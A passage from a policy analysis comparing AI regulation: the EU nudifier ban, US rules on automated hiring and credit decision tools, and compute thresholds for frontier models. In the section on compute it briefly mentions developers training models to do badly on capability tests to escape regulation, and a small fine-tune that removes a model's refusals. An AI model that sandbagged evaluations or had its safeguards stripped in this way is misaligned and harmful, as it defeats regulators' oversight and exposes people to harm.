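| Making a picture and keeping it private | Apparently not covered if the maker is a private individual | A crime in England and Wales | Not covered |
| Publishing the picture online | Not covered | A crime in England and Wales | A crime if its conditions are met |
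| Leaving the picture online after a complaint | Not covered, though the Digital Services Act may apply | Platform duties under the Online Safety Act | Banned after 48 hours |

The American law applies to the picture however someone made it, which avoids most of the definitions that cause trouble in Europe. Nobody has to decide whether a file of weights is an AI system or whether a filter was reasonable. The law also covers genuine photographs, which hurt victims just as much.

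Its weakness is that the victim has to discover the picture and ask for its removal, by which time her classmates may have copied it. The Act also gives her no remedy against the company that sold the tool. A ban on tools can prevent the picture from being made, but only if the authorities can find the provider and make it stop. Because the two approaches apply at different stages, a country has good reason to adopt both.

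### Objections from developers and on behalf of victims

A developer of open models can object that complying with the ban is impossible. Once thousands of people have downloaded a model, its developer can't monitor how they use it, improve the filter on their copies or take the copies back. The legislators partly accept this objection. They say that corrective measures must be reasonable for the system, including for the way its provider released it, and that the ban should not stop providers from developing a system's technical capabilities.

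The objection is therefore much stronger against a duty to monitor users than against precautions before release. A developer can remove sexual pictures from the training data, which affects every copy of the model until someone retrains it. Removing them may also make the model worse at drawing bodies for doctors and artists. The ban doesn't specify how much quality a developer must give up.

The ban could also catch harmless work. In *Addition to the AI Act*, an April 2026 policy brief for the research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann (2026) welcomed the planned ban but wanted legislators to make sure it spared legitimate uses. Recital 12 now protects medical images, try-on tools and non-realistic artistic nudes.

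Safety testing is less well protected. The legislators mention testers only when discussing child sexual abuse material. Under a literal reading, a tester who tries to make a model undress a real person without consent is using it for the prohibited purpose, even though the aim is to improve the filter. Testers can mostly avoid this by using invented people or volunteers. Political satire has no exception either, so a realistic AI nude of a president breaks the ban if its maker counts as a deployer. The legislators consider this limit on free expression justified, and it restricts satirists little because they may still draw cartoons.

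The main complaint from the victims' side is that the ban targets AI systems and doesn't help people whose pictures are already online. INHOPE points out that this material must still be reported and removed. The legislators reply in recital 16 that victims keep their rights under national law, such as the right to their own image. This preserves existing remedies but adds none, so it does little for victims in countries with slow courts.

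A company with adequate safeguards has not broken the ban even if its system produced a picture that harmed someone, and victims could object to this. But if the ban did not take safeguards into account, a provider would face a fine for any picture they failed to block, and few companies could offer an image generator. Considering safeguards is sensible for fines, but it would be less sensible for compensation, where the harm to the victim matters more than how careful the company was.

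### The first days of the ban

Mantzarlis (2026) found in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* that nine of the biggest nudifier sites were still online on the day the ban took effect. Millions of people in the EU visit these sites. Outsiders can't verify the sites' safeguards, which is a problem because the ban can depend on how well they work.

The ban clearly covers dedicated undressing sites, where enforcement is a bigger obstacle than the definition. The AI Office is responsible for Grok on X, but a national authority is normally responsible for a stand-alone site. A week before the ban began, 81 members of the European Parliament urged the Commission to enforce it actively instead of waiting for complaints. They also asked for an investigation of Meta and funding for victims, according to the Greens' press release *Nudifier-Verbot startet in 7 Tagen* (Grüne, 2026). Nearly 16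 months after the deadline, Austria had still not named an authority to enforce the ban, and The Brussels Times reports that the members were also concerned about Belgium and Croatia.

The Commission took its first public step under an older platform law, the Digital Services Act. On 2 December it asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta how nudifier apps reach people through their services, and what they have done about it. That law applies to the four even if they have not built a nudifier themselves. If they stop listing and advertising the apps, the makers will lose many of their customers, even where no national authority is ready to fine them.

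## Automated decision tools in New York City, Colorado and California

New York City, Colorado and California have each written rules for software that helps decide who gets a job. The Colorado and California rules also cover decisions about loans, housing, education and health care. All three sets of rules apply only if the software plays a large enough part in the decision, and the threshold differs among them.

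Suppose 500 people apply for a job and a program gives each of them a score from 0 to 100. One recruiter reads an application, forms a view and then glances at the score. A second gives the score the same weight as the applicant's experience and interview. A third hires by score alone. All three recruiters use the same program, so any bias in it is the same.

### How New York City narrowed its law

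New York City passed Local Law 144 in 2021, and it took effect in 2023. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) explains that employers may not use an "automated employment decision tool" unless it has had a bias audit within the past year. They must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates.

The auditor calculates the share of each sex and each racial or ethnic group that the tool selects, then divides each share by that of the group with the highest share. If the tool selects 30% of men and 24% of women, the ratio for women is 0.24/0.30, or 0.8. The employer must publish the ratios, but a low ratio has no legal consequence under this law.

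The law covers tools whose output, such as a score or recommendation, serves "to substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". In ordinary English, a score that counts for a third of the decision substantially assists it, so the second recruiter's use would seem to qualify. But in 2023 the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection adopted a rule that limits the phrase to three situations:

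- The employer relies on the output alone.
- The employer uses the output as one of several criteria and gives it more weight than any other.
- The employer uses the output to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including a person's judgement.

The third recruiter is still covered, but the second no longer is, because her three criteria count equally. If she weighted the score at 34% and the other two criteria at 33% each, the law would apply to her.

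A score's official weight can also understate its influence. Suppose the second recruiter averages the program's score with her own marks for experience and interviews, all out of 100, and the three are unrelated to one another. The program's scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, while her two sets of marks each have a standard deviation of 5. Each mark contributes to the differences between applicants in proportion to its variance, the square of the standard deviation, so the program's share is 20² / (20² + 5² + 5²), or 89%. The program's score largely determines who gets the job, even though its official weight is no greater than that of the other marks.

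Whether the law applies can also change from one stage of hiring to the next. Few recruiters would interview all 500 applicants. If the second recruiter interviews only the 50 with the highest scores, she rejects the other 450 on the score alone. The law covers that step because it applies to screening as well as hiring. An employer who looks only at the final choice could easily overlook the screening step.

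The city had some reason to narrow the phrase. A keyword search that helps a recruiter find applicants who speak Spanish also assists a decision, and auditing it every year would achieve little. But the city went much further than it needed to by excluding every tool whose output shares the top weight with another factor.

### Missing audits

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search 391 employers' websites for the required documents. The students found audits from 18 employers (4.6%). Other sources also report few audits. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites a count of 19 published in the law's first six months, and Cybersecurity Law Report's *NYC AI Audit Law* says an informal search that included the city's 20 largest employers found "surprisingly few."

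These numbers can't show how many employers broke the law. An employer with no published audit may be withholding one it should have published, may not use such a tool, or may use one in a way the rule doesn't cover. The compliance rate would be 4.6% if the law covered all 391 employers, but 90% if it covered only 20, including the 18 that published audits. Employers decide whether the law applies to them and don't have to tell anyone how they decided. Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance" because the absence of an audit is not evidence of compliance or violation.

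An outsider could tell the cases apart only by learning how recruiters use the scores. The city could make this easier by requiring employers that use scoring software but consider themselves exempt to publish a short explanation.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144. The review covered July 2023 to June 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The city had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's team examined the same 32 and found 17 potential cases, as RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports.

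Both teams looked at the same companies, so the choice of companies can't explain the gap. The gap is strong evidence that the department's checks were poor, but weaker evidence of how common violations are, because the 17 cases are only "potential" violations and an employer might still show that its tool falls outside the rule.

The department had also relied on complaints, but received only two in those two years. When auditors phoned the city's helpline to ask about these tools, three-quarters of their calls were misdirected. Better call handling would only partly fix this, because applicants who never learn that a program scored them won't know to complain. The auditors called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), and the department has promised to adopt most of their recommendations. The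 New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) separately requires a study of how these tools affect employees.

### The Colorado law that never took effect

Colorado's 2024 AI law, SB 24-205, had a much lower threshold. It covered any AI system that made a "consequential decision" or was a "substantial factor" in making one. A consequential decision was one with "a material legal or similarly significant effect" on whether someone got a job, a loan, housing, insurance or another listed service, or on what terms. A substantial factor had to come from an AI system, assist in the decision and be "capable of altering the outcome". The word "capable" could bring in even the tool whose score the first recruiter glanced at, because a very low score might have changed her mind, whether or not it did.

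The law also listed technologies that were not high-risk, including calculators, spreadsheets, databases and spell-checkers, unless they made a consequential decision or were a substantial factor in one. A system had to meet that same condition to be high-risk in the first place, so the list excluded almost nothing and mainly reassured people who used spreadsheets for other purposes.

EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) reports that attempts to amend Colorado's AI law failed during the regular 2025 session. Legislators then postponed its start from February to 30 June 2026, but later replaced it with a new act. Governor Jared Polis signed that act on 14 May 2026, and it applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. As of early December 2026, neither version is in force. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026)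 warned in May that a lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay the new act further.

The new act drops the impact assessments and risk-management programmes that the old one required, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*. It now mostly requires companies to give people information. A company must give notice that it uses a covered tool, and can do so with a prominent public posting. If the company then refuses someone a job or a loan, it has 30 days to explain what part the tool played. The person can have wrong data corrected and can ask for a human to review the decision, "to the extent commercially reasonable".

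### What "materially influence" means

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* covers tools used to "materially influence" a consequential decision. A tool's output must be "a non-de minimis factor" (more than a trivial one) and must affect the outcome, whereas previously it was enough that the output could affect it. Mondaq's *The Colorado AI Policy Work Group Proposes an Updated Framework* describes this as a higher bar than the 2024 one. CCIA (2026), a trade body for technology companies, still considers it far lower than California's and asked the state to tighten it.

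The act lets the attorney general clarify the phrase. In August 2026 the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) offered two definitions of a de minimis factor and asked the public to choose between them.

Under Standard 1, a factor is de minimis, in the usual sense, if it has only a "trifling, trivial, or incidental impact". A score can be more than trivial even if other factors mattered more. Under Standard 2, a factor is de minimis if it isn't a "substantial factor", and it may not be substantial if other factors "played a significantly larger role".

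The two standards could treat the second recruiter differently. Her score counts for a third of the decision, which is more than trifling, so Standard 1 covers it. Her employer can argue that Standard 2 does not, because the other two criteria together count for twice as much. New York compares the score with each of the other criteria separately, but the Colorado wording seems to allow adding them up. If so, an employer could take a tool outside the law by adding more criteria. Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* predicted that the choice of standard would decide whether some of the most common recruiting tools are covered.

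Standard 1 fits the act better. Legislators excluded "incidental, trivial, or clerical uses", which suggests they meant to cover the rest. But the department chose Standard 2 in an interim draft of 6 October. It has to adopt final rules on the act's disclosures and consumer rights by 1 January.

Under both standards, an output is presumed to be a material influence if it concerns the individual, the decision-maker reviewed it or used it to screen information, and the decision is consistent with it. The company can then produce evidence to the contrary. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, Crenshaw (2026) welcomes Standard 2 but objects that this presumption confuses correlation with causation. A careful reviewer who reaches the same conclusion as an accurate tool would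 appear to have merely followed it.

He is right that agreement is weak evidence. If a recruiter and a program each independently reject 90% of applicants, they will agree about 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). But a presumption only determines who has to produce the evidence, and the employer has it. Without a presumption, the attorney general would have to prove what a recruiter was thinking. Standard 1 also includes a simple way to avoid the presumption by recording a judgement before looking at the score.

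The presumption is also hard to apply in practice, because a company must give notice before it uses a covered tool but cannot know whether the decision will match the output until someone makes the decision. A cautious employer will therefore notify everyone, which is easy if a public posting is enough.

Consumer groups have the opposite complaint. In October a lawyer for EPIC, a privacy group, testified that many of the draft rules would let companies "continue to avoid responsibility", EPIC reported.

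### Calculators, spreadsheets and summaries

The new act covers technology that "uses computation" to produce an output about a person. It doesn't mention AI, so in principle it doesn't matter whether a simple credit scorecard counts as AI. But it exempts spreadsheets only if they need human analysis and don't use machine learning, so a lender with a scorecard in a spreadsheet may still have to decide whether logistic regression is machine learning.

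The act now exempts calculators and databases without the old proviso, and it defines neither term. If a lender's website has a program that tells people whether they qualify for a mortgage, the lender could call it an affordability calculator. A landlord might look up applicants in a database of past evictions and turn away anyone listed. In both cases, a wrong entry could keep someone from getting a home, which is the kind of harm the right to correct data is meant to prevent.

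Tools that only summarise or organise information for a human are also exempt. This sensibly excludes a program that puts applications in alphabetical order. But a language model that reduces each application to three sentences also determines what the recruiter will read. If it leaves out an applicant's best experience, she may lose the job even though the tool never scored or ranked her. A lawyer could argue that choosing what to include is an inference about her, but the exemption's wording supports the opposite reading.

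The exemption for fraud prevention is even broader. A bank that freezes a customer's account because of a fraud score can say that the freeze isn't a consequential decision, however heavily it relies on the score.

Crenshaw also wants to exclude tools that apply cut-offs chosen by people, because such tools "exercise no discretion of their own". The European exclusion of human-written rules rests on the same idea. This reasoning suits a law about unpredictable software better than a law about correcting mistakes, because a fixed cut-off rejects an applicant whose file shows the wrong exam grade just as surely as a neural network does.

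### How California moved from assisting to replacing

The California Privacy Protection Agency narrowed California's rules as it drafted them. An early draft in 2023 covered even technology that only helped a person decide. The formal proposal of November 2024 covered tools that replaced human decision-making or "substantially" facilitated it, for example by producing a score that a reviewer used as a primary factor. The final text covers only technology used to "replace human decisionmaking or substantially replace human decisionmaking".

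Technology and business groups and Governor Gavin Newsom lobbied for changes, according to IAPP's *CPPA board finalizes long awaited ADMT risk assessment rules*. Newsom urged the CPPA not to stifle the AI industry, according to Bloomberg Government's *California's ADMT Regulations Reshape the AI Business Landscape*. Consumer Watchdog warned in *CA Privacy Agency OKs Watered Down Algorithmic Regulations* that companies would escape the rules by having humans supervise decisions "in name only". The board approved the final text by five votes to none in July 2025. Companies must comply from 1 January 2027, according to the CPPA's *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025).

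The new definition probably had a large effect. The news site CalMatters reported in May 2025 that the agency's staff expected the revised rules to exempt 90% of the businesses originally covered. The revisions also dropped some duties on behavioural advertising, so the new definition accounts for only part of that expected drop.

A tool substantially replaces a human if the business uses its output to make a decision without "human involvement". *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) lists three conditions for that involvement: the reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision.

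These conditions answer part of Consumer Watchdog's objection, because a clerk who approves whatever appears on the screen doesn't meet them. But they cover only what the reviewer knows and does, not how much the score counts. A trained recruiter could read every file, think about it and then follow the program's ranking 500 times out of 500, and her employer could still say that a human was involved. Colorado's definition of a proper human review adds that the reviewer must not "default to the system output", but the state applies this to reviews after a refusal, not to deciding which tools are covered.

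California places heavier duties than Colorado on businesses whose tools qualify. They must explain the tool before using it and generally let people opt out or appeal to a human. Neither option is required for a hiring tool that is used only to assess ability and works without unlawful discrimination. California's rules don't cover many smaller businesses, while Colorado's act sets no minimum business size.

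The California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA) removed all references to AI from the rules. One commenter feared that companies would claim exemption because their software was AI, but the CPPA replied that the rules apply regardless of the technology. The removal therefore seems to leave no gap, though the argument is now about what counts as human involvement rather than what counts as AI.

### When the score is the decision

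The EU's data protection law also has a rule that depends on a human's role. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly serious effects. Companies may make such decisions only on limited grounds, such as explicit consent, and must normally offer human intervention. As with the ban on crime prediction, the word "solely" seems to make the rule easy to avoid, since a bank can have an employee sign each refusal.

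The EU Court of Justice closed much of that gap in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the SCHUFA judgment, which treats a credit score as a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A woman who had been refused a loan asked the credit agency SCHUFA about the data behind her score. SCHUFA explained in general terms how it calculated scores but wouldn't reveal the weights, which it called a trade secret.

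The dispute was about whether a score is a decision. Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal blog, explains that nobody disputed that a program produced the score or that refusing credit is serious. The Court relied on the German court's finding that a low score led the bank to refuse "in almost all cases". Passages quoted in Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* explain that the law would leave a gap if only the bank's last step counted. The bank might not have the information the customer needs, and the agency that has it would have no duty to give it to her.

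California's test is whether a human took part at the end, while the Court looks at how often the end result follows the score. Having a person sign the refusal is therefore much less useful for avoiding the Court's test. The weakness of that test is that the agency's duties depend on how its customers use the score. The same score can count as a decision when it goes to one bank and as information when it goes to another, and the agency may not know which. The Court also didn't define "strongly". A refusal rate close to 100% is enough, but it is unclear whether 70% would be.

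### Three recruiters under the tests

The table applies the tests to the three recruiters, assuming that nobody used the score to screen people out earlier and that the third recruiter follows the ranking without studying the applications.

| Test | Glances at the score | Weighs it equally with two other criteria | Follows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, wording of the law | Probably not covered | Arguably covered | Covered |
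| New York City, after the 2023 rule | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
| Colorado, 2024 law | Arguable | Covered | Covered |
| Colorado, Standard 1 | Presumed covered if she agrees with the score, but she can rebut this | Covered if the score affects the outcome | Covered |
| Colorado, Standard 2 | The same, and easier to rebut | Doubtful | Covered |
| California | Not covered | Not covered if she analyses the file properly | Covered |
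| SCHUFA judgment | Not a decision | Doubtful | The score is the decision |

Every test covers the third recruiter, and most would not cover the first. The tests differ on the second, who is probably the most typical, since few employers admit to letting a program choose their staff. If the program lowers women's scores by ten points, some women will miss out on a job under the second recruiter's method too, though fewer than under the third's.

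How much of that middle group a law should cover depends on the duties it imposes. Colorado's duties are light. Covering her would require her employer to provide a notice and some explanations, so Standard 2 gives up a good deal of protection to avoid a small burden. California's opt-out is more burdensome because the employer has to run a second process for everyone who opts out, so a higher threshold is easier to defend there. The burden of New York's audit falls somewhere in between. The vendor can often arrange one audit for many clients, which makes the city's narrow rule harder to justify.

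Lawmakers could also measure a score's influence instead of describing it. An employer could hide the score for a random tenth of applications and compare the results with the rest. The score has little influence if low-scoring applicants are rejected just as often when the recruiter can't see it, but a lot if they do much better, whatever weight the company's policy gives it. The test needs enough applicants to be reliable, so it wouldn't suit a small firm that hires twice a year. It would be cheap for a large employer and would give regulators evidence besides the recruiter's own account.

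## Computing-power thresholds for the most capable models

Laws on the most capable AI models rely on the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Engineers call this number training compute and count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is a single addition or multiplication.

A numerical threshold is clearer than a phrase such as "materially influence", but it is based on the computation used to train a model rather than the capabilities that worry legislators.

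### The European thresholds

Article 3(63) of the EU AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks". The definition contains no number, and Recital 97 says it should rest on how the model functions.

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations (a 1 followed by 23 zeros) and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. The figure is only indicative, so a provider can point to what the model does. The Commission first proposed 10²², but raised the figure because some of the models behind its proposal came from academic and non-profit researchers, whom it didn't consider typical of the developers the AI Act should cover.

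The Act itself sets a higher threshold in Article 51, under which a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". Such a model counts as carrying systemic risk, so its provider has extra duties, including protecting the model against theft. An open-source model also loses its exemption from some documentation duties.

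*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission also gained the power to inspect models and restrict their sale when enforcement began in August 2026. Providers have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply with the rules.

### The American thresholds

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations. It applies to "foundation models", which are trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. A foundation model above the threshold is a "frontier model". The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes by the developer. A 2023 presidential order on AI, since revoked, used the same figure, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency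 and audit requirements*.

A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained a frontier model or started to. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Only large frontier developers have to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. Smaller ones must still publish basic facts about each model they release and report critical safety incidents. But the law's civil penalties apply only to large frontier developers, so the state can't fine smaller ones for breaking these rules.

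New York and Illinois now use the same thresholds.

| Law | Model threshold | Company threshold | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²³ suggests a general-purpose model; 10²⁵ creates a presumption of systemic risk | None | August 2025 |
| California, SB 53 | More than 10²⁶, including later fine-tuning | $500 million in revenue for the fuller duties | January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | The same | The same, with an exemption for academic research at the state's universities | January 2027 |
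| Illinois, SB 315 | The same | The same | January 2027, with audits from 2028 |

The definitions in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* closely follow California's. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* confirms that the enacted law sets the threshold at 10²⁶ and notes that the law is the first in the country to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers.

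The version of the RAISE Act that New York's governor signed in December 2025 defined a large developer as one that had trained a frontier model and spent over $100 million on training compute for such models. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the March 2026 amendments. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that they replaced this spending test with California's revenue test.

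Spending was arguably a better indicator of risk than revenue. A laboratory that has raised billions from investors and trained an enormous model may have earned very little in the previous year. Such a laboratory would have counted as large under New York's spending test but doesn't under the revenue test.

### Estimating a model's training compute

For many language models, a developer can estimate training compute with a short formula:

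C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of tokens, or pieces of words, in the training text. The 6 comes from adding the roughly two operations per parameter needed to process each token to the roughly four needed to work out how to adjust the parameters.

Meta trained its 2024 model Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Training therefore took 6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²), or about 3.8 × 10²⁵, operations. This is nearly four times the EU's threshold for systemic risk but well below California's threshold.

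The Chinese company DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens. The model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. With the active parameters, the formula gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴, a third of the EU's systemic-risk threshold. Someone who entered all 671 billion would get 6.0 × 10²⁵ and wrongly conclude that the model was far above the threshold. The Commission's formula refers to the total number of parameters, but the Commission limits it to "dense" models, which use all their parameters for every token.

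A developer can also estimate the number of operations from its hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. In one of the Commission's examples, a company used 370,000 hours of chip time at a peak of 989 trillion operations a second. If the chips achieved half their peak speed, the total is about 6.6 × 10²³ operations.

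The Commission accepts estimates within a 30% margin of error. A company that honestly estimates 9 × 10²⁴ may therefore have used 1.17 × 10²⁵, which is above the threshold. This matters only for models close to the threshold, and any numerical limit has borderline cases.

Outsiders find the calculation much harder because companies seldom publish the parameter and token counts of their leading closed models. As a result, the public can't easily check which models are covered.

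### What the number misses

Training DeepSeek-V3 took less than a tenth of the compute used to train Llama 3.1 405B, yet it scored higher on most benchmarks in DeepSeek's own tests. If legislators were right to worry about what Llama could do, they had similar reasons to worry about DeepSeek-V3, but the Act presumes systemic risk only for Llama.

This gap widens as training methods improve. If better methods halve the compute needed for a given level of ability each year, a model trained in 2027 with 1.25 × 10²⁴ operations could match one that took 10²⁵ in 2024, but it would fall well below the threshold.

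Distillation, which means training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, is another way to get a capable model with little compute. For example, a company could train a model with a trillion parameters on 20 trillion tokens, using 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, which is above every threshold. It could then use that model to generate a trillion tokens of text and train a second model with 30 billion parameters on them. Training the second model would take only 1.8 × 10²³ operations.

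The Commission says that the provider of a small model trained on a larger model's text need not count the compute used to train the larger model. The provider must count the operations used to generate the text if it isn't publicly accessible, which adds about 2 × 10²⁴ operations. The small model's total is then about 2.2 × 10²⁴, less than a quarter of the EU's systemic-risk threshold, even if it has learned much of what the larger model can do. A developer who buys the text from a competitor would also have to guess how much compute the competitor used to generate it.

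A 2025 draft of New York's AI safety law, published by the New York State Senate, counted a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model. The version signed that December kept the rule for distilled models that cost more than $5 million in compute, according to JD Supra. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended in 2026, drops this useful protection to match California's law, which has no such clause.

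Training compute also doesn't include the computation a model does when someone uses it. Many models now reason at length before answering, and longer reasoning often gives better results on hard problems. A model with 37 billion active parameters needs about 3.7 × 10¹³ operations to write 500 tokens. If it reasons for 500,000 tokens, it needs about a thousand times as many operations, but its training compute stays the same. The reinforcement learning that teaches a model to reason this way does count, because it is part of training.

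The same is true of the software around a model. A developer can give a model a web browser, a place to run programs and a hundred copies of itself to work with. This may let it carry out a cyberattack that it could only describe before, without adding any operations to the count. When a provider argues that a model above the threshold isn't among the most advanced, the Commission advises the provider to describe the tools it expects the model to use. But tools don't affect whether a model crosses the threshold.

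California's legislators accept in their findings that some models outside their definition, whether from smaller companies or behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and say that more legislation may be needed then.

### What the number catches needlessly

Some large models can do only one thing. If a speech-transcription model took 10²⁴ operations to train, it would meet the Commission's test for a general-purpose model, which is based on training computation and type of output. The Commission would still exclude it because it can't perform a wide range of tasks. A chess or weather model trained with the same amount of computation would fail the test because it produces no language, images or video.

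These exclusions work well, and the American laws have a similar safeguard in their definition of a foundation model. General models of modest ability are harder to exclude. If a company used 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train a model on badly chosen data, the model could be worse than free alternatives, but the Act would still presume that it was one of the most advanced in the world.

The lower threshold can also cover very small models. In the Commission's list of examples, a language model with 600 million parameters is above 10²³ because its developer trained it on 36 trillion tokens, while one with 3.8 billion parameters is below because its developer used only 3.3 trillion. Few people would expect the smaller model to be more likely to count as general-purpose. The mistake does little harm, though, since the duties at this level mostly concern documentation and copyright.

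### The case for counting compute

The Commission calls training compute an "imperfect proxy" for ability but the most suitable one at present. Training compute combines model size and the amount of training data in one figure, and a developer can estimate it before training starts. According to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*, a Commission spokesperson said companies should find it fairly easy to check whether they are covered.

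If a threshold depended on tests of what a model can do instead of on compute, companies couldn't plan for their duties, because they would see the results only after building the model. Test scores also depend on who runs the test and how hard they try to get good results. A developer who wanted to avoid regulation could train a model to do badly on the relevant questions. Of Schuett's six requirements for a legal definition, compute does best on precision and practicability, which would be hardest for definitions based on ability to meet.

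Defenders of compute thresholds add that the number only has to serve as a first filter, picking out models for the authorities to examine more closely. This is a good defence of the European rule, because 10²⁵ only creates a presumption and the Commission can correct mistakes in both directions. It is a much weaker defence of the state laws in California, New York and Illinois, where 10²⁶ is part of the definition itself. A developer there can't argue that a model above the line is harmless, and no official can add a dangerous model below it.

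### How the EU can correct mistakes

The Commission can designate a model trained with less than 10²⁵ floating-point operations as carrying systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above that threshold. It can act on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The criteria in Annex XIII include the model's size, training data, test results and number of users, so the Commission could designate a distilled model or an efficient one like DeepSeek-V3.

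Designation has a weakness because it depends on someone noticing the model. As Article 51 is worded, a model that matches the most advanced ones carries systemic risk regardless of its training compute. But its provider must notify the Commission only if the model crosses the numerical threshold or results from a large enough modification of a model that already carries systemic risk.

A provider whose model exceeds the 10²⁵ threshold can try to rebut the presumption by showing that the model isn't among the most advanced. The provider has to supply the evidence, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. It can't rely on its safeguards, because the Commission regards them as a way of managing the risk rather than proof that there is none. That seems right, since anyone who obtained the model's weights might be able to remove the safeguards.

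The Commission can also use a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation, to change the threshold or add other measures such as benchmarks. California's legislators kept more control. They dropped a plan to let the Attorney General adjust the definition, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Instead, the state's Department of Technology must recommend changes every year, starting by 1 January 2027. It must consider whether developers can tell in advance if they are covered and whether outsiders can verify it. A compute threshold makes it easy for developers to tell in advance, but hard for outsiders to verify.

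### The one-third rule for modified models

Many companies adapt someone else's model instead of training their own. The European Commission treats such a company as the provider of a new model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative threshold is a modification that uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. Even then, the company's documentation duties cover only its changes, as the Commission's *General FAQ* explains.

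A third of the computing power used to train Llama 3.1 405B is about 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations. A company could use 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations to change Llama, enough to put a new model above the systemic-risk threshold, and still be below the one-third mark. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, the Commission sets the mark at a third of 10²⁵ instead, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴, so a company that knows less about the model faces a stricter limit.

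A more serious problem is that dangerous changes can take very little computing power. Suppose someone trains Llama on 10 million tokens of examples that teach it to answer requests it would normally refuse. By the usual formula, this takes about 2.4 × 10¹⁹ operations, less than a millionth of the original training. It could change the model's risks far more than a large training run to improve its Finnish.

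The Commission could still call such a change significant, because the one-third threshold is only indicative. But a business that stays below it will expect to be exempt, and the Commission presents the rule as a way to spare ordinary modifiers. It concedes that few modifications may currently reach the threshold and says the rule is mainly meant for larger ones in the future.

### Five models under the thresholds

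The table applies the thresholds to the two historical models and three invented ones, as if all five had been released after the laws took effect.

| Model | Training compute | EU AI Act | State laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Presumed to carry systemic risk | Not a frontier model |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | General-purpose, with systemic risk only if it matches the most advanced models or the Commission designates it | Not a frontier model |
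| Small model distilled from a frontier model | 2.2 × 10²⁴ | The same as DeepSeek-V3 | Not a frontier model |
| Speech transcription model | 10²⁴ | Not general-purpose | Not a foundation model |
| Frontier model from a laboratory with $50 million in revenue | 2 × 10²⁶ | Presumed to carry systemic risk | Frontier model, but not from a large frontier developer |

The distilled model and the low-revenue laboratory are the clearest gaps. The EU can deal with both if the Commission pays attention to the distilled model, but the states can do little about either until their legislatures change the law.

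### Pressure to raise the European threshold

According to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025), France and Germany wanted a higher EU threshold in July 2025 to reduce the burden on their own companies. Yoshua Bengio, who has warned of severe risks from AI, also supported a revision, along with a mechanism for rebuttal. In April 2026, Bertuzzi (2026) reported that tens of models would probably cross the 10²⁵ threshold within months, but that the Commission had not committed to changing it. No change is known to have followed. According to Mondaq, the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed the high-risk rules but left the timetable for general-purpose models alone.

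The case for raising the threshold is that the Act is meant to single out "the most advanced models", and tens of models can't all be among the most advanced. As companies spend more on training, a fixed threshold covers more and more models that are well behind the leading ones.

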